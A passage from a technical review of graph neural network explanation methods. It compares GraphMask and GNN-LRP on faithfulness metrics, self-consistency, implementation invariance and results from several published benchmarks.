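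### Why one faithfulness score cannot replace another

The scores disagree on this benchmark because they alter the graphs in different ways. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write sufficiency scores in one common form:

$$\text{Suf}_{d,\,p_R}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)\big]$$

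The evaluator samples altered graphs from the distribution $p_R$, all of which contain the explanation, and uses $d$ to measure the change in output. For some networks and graphs, changing $p_R$ alone can provably move the score across its whole range. In the violet node example, deleting edges leaves the output unchanged, but deleting blue nodes can reverse it. If a bank reported a high faithfulness score for its loan decisions without stating $p_R$ and $d$, its customers would therefore learn very little.

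The proof is stronger evidence than the accompanying comparison of three self-explaining networks. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 with one distribution, but their order changed with another, where LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs.

Another weakness of the necessity scores Fid+ and robust Fid+ is that they do not penalise irrelevant edges. Suppose that only one edge matters. With a removal rate of 0.1, robust Fid+ deletes that edge in 10% of samples, whether the explanation contains one irrelevant edge or nine. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, set from the average size of graphs in the dataset. If that number were one, deletion would remove the important edge half the time from the two-edge explanation, but only a tenth of the time from the ten-edge one. On a synthetic dataset, expanding GSAT's explanations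 from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% lowered the score based on fixed-number deletion from 54 to 34, while robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21.

A perfect score is not always a good goal either. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they never map different inputs to the same internal vectors. In such a network, any change to the part of the graph within its reach changes the output, however slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation is then everything within reach. For graph classification, that is the whole graph, whatever the network has learned. To get a useful explanation, the evaluator therefore has to accept some change in output and choose how much.

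### Running a network on its own explanation

A self-explaining network can also be tested by running it on its own explanation and checking whether it selects the same edges again, which requires no choice of random alterations. It often does not, and Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine why in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The extractor scores edges using node vectors, which depend on messages from neighbours. Weakening some edges changes these messages, and therefore the scores, even though the network's weights stay the same.

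In graphs with a planted pattern, the scores of edges inside the pattern hardly changed, while those of some other edges changed a lot. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a stable signal for or against inclusion, while the scores of others depend on their surroundings. As evidence, they report that the scores of edges outside the pattern tended to change more when the scores of neighbouring edges did. When they set the penalty on large explanations too high, edges inside the pattern also became unstable, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but they are correlational and do not identify the signals.

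They use the instability to correct the scores:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores in the two runs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 gets a corrected score of 0.54, so it ranks below an edge that stays at 0.7. The correction improved agreement with the ground truth in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. Its effect on Fid- was mixed, so the gains are mainly in plausibility.

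An earlier method, described by Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trains for stability directly by fine-tuning a network so that its explanations from the two runs match. On their project page, they present self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, meaning that the prediction stays the same when only the explanation is kept. But a network could select different edges in the second run and still give the same prediction. Self-consistency instead implies faithfulness, because if the extractor selects the same explanation both times, the classifier receives the same input and must give the same prediction.

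Self-consistency therefore guarantees a perfect Fid-, but a false explanation can pass both tests. In the red and blue example, the extractor selects the green node again when given only that node, so the explanation is stable even though it is false.

### Does the problem reach GraphMask and GNN-LRP?

The experiments by Azzolin and colleagues cover only self-explaining networks, so what follows is an argument from how GraphMask and GNN-LRP work.

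A degenerate explanation needs a predictor that can decode the selector's choice, and GraphMask's GNN cannot learn to do this because its weights are frozen. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues train the baseline messages that replace masked ones, and a baseline could turn the selector's choice into a signal that the GNN already responds to.

Suppose that a node in the last layer adds up two messages. The "answer message" is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the "constant message" is always 3. The network answers yes if the sum is above 3. With a baseline of 1, the following mask reproduces both sums exactly:

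| | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Gate on the answer message | Closed | Closed |
| Gate on the constant message | Open | Closed |
| Masked sum | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The false mask never keeps the message that carried the answer. A correct mask would keep that message and replace the constant one with a baseline of 3, which also reproduces both sums. The false mask would score better under GraphMask's objective because it keeps a message only when the answer is yes, while the correct mask keeps one in every graph.

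This requires two conditions. First, a single baseline must happen to produce the right sums in a network that cannot adapt to it. The numbers in this example allow that, but it should be harder with many messages and many different graphs. Second, the gate on the constant message must depend on the answer, so an earlier layer must already have stored the answer in one of the two nodes. The one-layer star network has no earlier layer, so GraphMask's good result there does not test for this problem.

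An evaluator could adapt EST to look for such masks by keeping the gates fixed and restoring random subsets of the closed messages. In the example, when the answer is no, restoring only the constant message raises the sum from 2 to 4 and changes the answer to yes. Under the correct mask, restoring the constant message changes nothing.

GNN-LRP has no selector and trains nothing, so it cannot develop its own code, but it can reproduce one that the network contains. In the red and blue example, the classifier could multiply each node's vector by the score from the extractor. If GNN-LRP treated these scores as constants, as Ali and colleagues treat attention weights, the violet node would receive all the relevance. The red and blue nodes would receive none, because they affect the output only through the scores. The relevance would still add up to the output, so a conservation check would not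 reveal the omission. Removing blue nodes until red is in the majority would reveal it, because the answer would change even though those nodes had no relevance.

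## How do edge masks and relevant walks compare?

GraphMask and GNN-LRP provide different guarantees, and neither implies the other. GraphMask keeps the output close to the original when baselines replace all the rejected messages at once, while GNN-LRP gives walks signed scores that add up to the output.

### Messages that cancel and messages that duplicate each other

Suppose a node in a one-layer network receives messages of 5, −5 and 2, and the output is their sum, 2. Each message is a separate walk whose relevance equals its value. If the baseline is 0, a mask that keeps only the message of 2 leaves the output unchanged. Both guarantees hold, but the mask discards the two messages whose relevance is largest in magnitude.

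A user could not work out either explanation from the other. Keeping only the message with the highest relevance would give an output of 5, not 2. The mask rejects both large messages, but replacing just one of them changes the output to −3 or 7. GraphMask's judgment that messages are superfluous therefore applies to the whole set, not to each one separately.

Whether GraphMask would learn this mask depends on the other graphs. If the network always subtracts exactly what it adds, the gate network can close both gates everywhere. If the two messages cancel only in this graph, closing both gates would change the output for other graphs, so the gate network should learn to keep them open. The walk scores are the same in both cases because GNN-LRP is applied to one graph at a time.

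Duplicate messages cause a different mismatch. Suppose two edges each carry a message of 1, and the output is their sum $s$, capped at 1. A network can compute this as $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$. Either message alone gives the full output, so a mask needs to keep only one. LRP with $\gamma = 0$ gives each message 0.5. A user who read these shares as effects would expect removing one edge to halve the output, but it stays at 1. The mask alone would not show that the network had received the same evidence twice.

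A mask may not preserve the network's prediction on a new graph, and one run of the network shows whether it does. But the walk scores always sum to the network's output as long as the fractions in each step add up to 1, so a correct sum confirms only that the code works.

### Should equivalent networks get the same explanation?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that LRP lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Their example is a layer that sums the messages from neighbouring nodes, followed by one of two small networks that compute the same function, taken from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's 2017 paper introducing integrated gradients. LRP scores the summed messages differently in the two cases, which changes the scores of the edges below. Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider this important because language-processing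 models often have a large network on top of the GNN.

The following pair shows the effect. For inputs $t_1$ and $t_2$ that are not negative, these two functions are always equal:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(t_1 - t_2 - 1) \qquad\qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(t_1 - 1) - t_2\big)$$

At $t_1 = 3$ and $t_2 = 1$, both $f$ and $g$ output 1. In $f$, a single neuron receives 3 and −1, so LRP divides the output of 1 in those proportions, into 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner neuron first reduces the 3 to 2. The outer neuron then receives 2 and −1, which become the scores.

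| Method | Scores in $f$ | Scores in $g$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with γ = 0, biases left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 |

Gradient times input is invariant because equal functions have equal gradients, but the sum of its scores differs from the output by the size of the bias. Integrated gradients is also invariant, and here its scores do sum to the output, so a method can have both properties. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues see no clear way to use integrated gradients to find relevant paths, especially in deep networks on large graphs.

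The best defence of LRP is that explanations of how networks work should differ when the networks work differently. For example, two networks, each with two layers, can both give each node the sum of its neighbours' starting values. The "early" network passes messages in the first layer and leaves the nodes unchanged in the second, while the "late" network does the reverse. If A starts at 1 and B is its neighbour, LRP correctly gives the relevant walk as A→B→B for the early network and A→A→B for the late one.

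GraphMask would not be invariant here either, because it would keep the edge A–B in the first layer of the early network and in the second layer of the late one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues intend this, since they set out to find the layer in which a network uses each edge, and strict invariance would rule that out. An erasure search that removes whole edges from the input graph is invariant, but it can't identify the layer.

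The defence is weaker for $f$ and $g$. They apply the bias at different points, and the scores of 2 and −1 match what reaches the outer neuron in $g$, but the −0.5 in $f$ doesn't match any value the network computes. It results from LRP's convention of spreading the effect of the bias over both inputs in proportion to their contributions.

A positive $\gamma$ can make scores differ for even less reason. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 2 adds a message of 1 from A and a message of 1 from C. Each message gets a relevance of 1. Now suppose another network stores A's message twice and adds the copies with weights of 2 and −1, so the neuron still receives a total of 1 from A. With $\gamma = 1$, however, the contributions count as 4, −1 and 2, so A gets 1.2 and C gets 0.8. A user seems unlikely to want to know about this difference in mechanism.

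One way to settle such cases is to check whether any change to the scored messages would distinguish the networks. Suppressing the first-layer message from A to B lowers B's value from 1 to 0 in the early network and has no effect in the late one, so their explanations should differ. No change to $t_1$ or $t_2$ can distinguish $f$ from $g$, so if the scores are supposed to describe the messages, the objection to LRP is right in this case. GraphMask would treat $f$ and $g$ alike, because its gates take the same messages as input and its objective depends only on the output.

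### Practical differences

The two methods also place different demands on the user.

| | GraphMask | GNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | An edge in one layer, kept or rejected | A walk through all layers, with a signed score |
| Training data | Many graphs, which need no labels | None |
| Access to the model | Node vectors, messages, gradients and the ability to replace messages | All weights and activations, and the ability to change the backward pass |
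| Architectures | Any GNN in which the user can replace messages | GCN, GIN, spectral networks, GraphSAGE with mean aggregation, SchNet and VGG-16; attention and normalisation need extra rules |
| Cost | Training once per task, then two forward runs per graph | One forward and backward pass per walk; faster algorithms exist for subgraph scores and the strongest walks |
| Stability | Masks vary with the random seed (kappa of 0.65 to 0.79) | Same scores on every run, but they depend on γ |

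GraphMask's training data need no labels, but they still matter because a gate network trained on one kind of graph may mask the wrong edges in another. GNN-LRP avoids this problem but needs a suitable propagation rule for every type of layer. Schnake and colleagues suggest reducing the computation GNN-LRP requires by first scoring walks between groups of nodes, then dividing only the strongest into walks between single nodes.

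### GraphMask on citation networks

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, compared GraphMask with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They applied the methods to a two-layer GCN, a two-layer graph attention network (GAT), and GCNII, a GCN variant that can have many more layers.

The main measure, explanation confidence, is 1 minus the relative change in the predicted class's probability when the network is given only the explanation. If the probability changes from 0.8 to 0.6, the confidence is 0.75. For each node, an explainer's score is the largest share of edges it could remove while keeping the confidence at a given level between 0.50 and 0.95. GraphMask did best, especially at high confidence levels.

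They also report Fid+ and the change in accuracy when only the explanation remains, averaged over explanations that leave out 50% to 95% of the edges.

| Dataset and network | Fid+, GNNExplainer | Fid+, PGExplainer | Fid+, GraphMask | Accuracy change, GNNExplainer | Accuracy change, PGExplainer | Accuracy change, GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.39 | 0.22 | **0.58** | −0.27 | −0.48 | **−0.02** |
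| Cora, GAT | **0.45** | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.22 | −0.35 | **−0.01** |
| Cora, GCNII | 0.28 | 0.11 | **0.60** | **0.02** | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.31** | −0.09 | −0.18 | **−0.03** |
| Pubmed, GAT | 0.38 | 0.14 | **0.46** | −0.09 | −0.22 | **−0.01** |
| Pubmed, GCNII | 0.18 | – | **0.58** | **−0.03** | – | −0.09 |

GraphMask has the best Fid+ in five of the six cases and loses the least accuracy in four. The two exceptions for accuracy are the deep networks, with 64 layers on Cora and 16 on Pubmed, where GraphMask loses the most. (PGExplainer ran out of memory on the deep Pubmed network.)

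Li and colleagues report a version of GraphMask trained separately on each example, so these results are not evidence for amortisation. They found that this version did better than the one trained on the whole dataset, and left the reason to future work. Hindsight bias is a plausible reason, because explanation confidence rewards the smallest set of edges that reproduces a prediction.

Li and colleagues attribute GraphMask's lead to its separate decisions for each layer. That advantage could partly reflect how the test counts edges. Suppose a node has four neighbours, each with four more neighbours, which makes 20 edges leading towards the node. In the second layer of a two-layer network, only the four edges that reach the node itself can affect its prediction. GraphMask can reject the other 16 second-layer messages, 40% of the 40 messages across both layers, without affecting the prediction.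 If the test counts edges separately in each layer, these rejections count in GraphMask's favour, but a method with one mask for all layers can't reject messages in the second layer alone.

### Faithfulness and stability against random baselines

In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) tested GraphMask, six other explainers and two random baselines on nine datasets. To measure unfaithfulness, they made small changes to a node's features and edges, then compared the network's predictions with and without a mask that kept the top 25% of edges or features. To measure instability, they compared the explanations before and after such changes. Lower scores are better on both measures.

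| Method | Credit, unfaithfulness | Credit, instability | Ogbn-arxiv, unfaithfulness | Ogbn-arxiv, instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | **0.012** | **0.036** | 0.586 | **0.125** |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.225 | **0.260** | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |

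GraphMask ranks first of nine for faithfulness on the credit data, which concern people who may default on payments, and last on ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network. On most of the nine datasets, random edges were the most faithful. Even random edges changed the predictions on the credit data by only 0.020, so the network seems to depend little on which edges remain. GraphMask's small lead there is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are better.

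GraphMask is the most stable method on both datasets. The paper also proves that, with a fixed gate network, GraphMask's gates change by at most a constant times the change in the node vectors that the gate network reads. This bound applies to similar inputs, not to different training runs. A mask can easily be stable in this sense without being faithful, since one that ignored its input would be perfectly stable. On ogbn-arxiv, GraphMask is both the most stable method and the least faithful.

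### When a simple gradient does as well

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on a wider range of tasks. They used five datasets, three for classification and two for regression (predicting a number), each with a node task and an edge task. For each task, they explained 100 predictions from two-layer GCNs and GATs, generating about two million explanations in total.

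Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, tests an explainer's ranking of edges. The evaluator removes up to 100 edges in ranked order, stopping when the prediction changes, and compares the output at each step with the output after removals in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more. The table gives the results for edges.

| Task | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer | GraphMask |
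|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.86 | **0.87** | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Node regression | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Edge classification | 0.83 | **0.84** | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Edge regression | 0.97 | **0.98** | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Input × gradient matches integrated gradients and beats the methods designed for graphs. It takes at most 0.03 seconds per explanation. Rankings of node features gave a similar result. Amara and colleagues had also found in GraphFramEx that gradient methods did best on graphs with complex structure.

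GraphMask also needed the most edge removals to change a prediction in all four tasks, and Nerini and colleagues advise against using it. That advice may not apply to GraphMask as published, for two reasons:

- **The implementation.** Their framework builds on PyTorch Geometric, whose altered version of GraphMask trains afresh for each graph. GraphMask took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation on average, which is consistent with such training. The benchmark also lists feature scores for GraphMask, which the published method does not produce.
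- **The need for a ranking.** If GraphMask keeps 30 edges, all with scores close to 1, the order in which the evaluator removes them is almost arbitrary. Pertinence also counts ties with the random order as failures, so a score below 0.5 does not have to mean that an explanation is worse than random.

Nerini and colleagues say GraphMask scores low because it has no access to the model's internals and relies on random perturbations. That description does not match the published method, whose gates take the node vectors and messages of every layer as input.

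The benchmark gives no direct evidence about GNN-LRP because its inclusion rules excluded that method, along with PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GraphLIME, DEGREE and CLEAR. An explainer had to work for nodes and edges and for classification and regression, score both features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. The LRP in the table is the ordinary kind, which does not keep walks separate. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias. Their own library is proprietary, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

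Ordinary LRP did worse than input × gradient in Nerini and colleagues' experiments, but Schnake and colleagues found the opposite. When they used only node scores in node flipping, LRP beat input × gradient in nine of ten comparisons, including 13.18 to 9.46 for adding nodes on VGG-16. Depth could explain part of the disagreement, since gradients become noisier in deeper networks and Nerini and colleagues used only two layers. But LRP also did better on Schnake and colleagues' GIN, which also has two layers. Differences in the LRP rules, the tasks and how each study removed parts of the graph may all have contributed.

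### The missing direct comparison

GNN-LRP appears in a different group of studies. According to Amara and colleagues' overview, a 2020 survey by Yuan and colleagues included GNN-LRP alongside GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and three other methods, but not GraphMask. Longa and colleagues note that this survey tested only a simple GCN. They also criticise the comparison by Li and colleagues for covering only node classification and only three explainers, which do not represent the range of available approaches. The GraphXAI benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues includes neither GraphMask nor GNN-LRP.

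None of these benchmarks runs GraphMask and GNN-LRP on the same trained network, so their rankings can't show which of the two is better. The two methods could be compared directly on a GCN or a GIN. The evaluator would first add up the scores of all walks that use a given message. In the path A–B–C, this total equals the drop in the output when that message is set to zero. The evaluator could then keep as many of the top-scoring messages as GraphMask keeps, replace the rest with baselines, and compare the outputs. The baselines would have to be fitted separately for each method, because GraphMask's baselines are trained to work with its masks.
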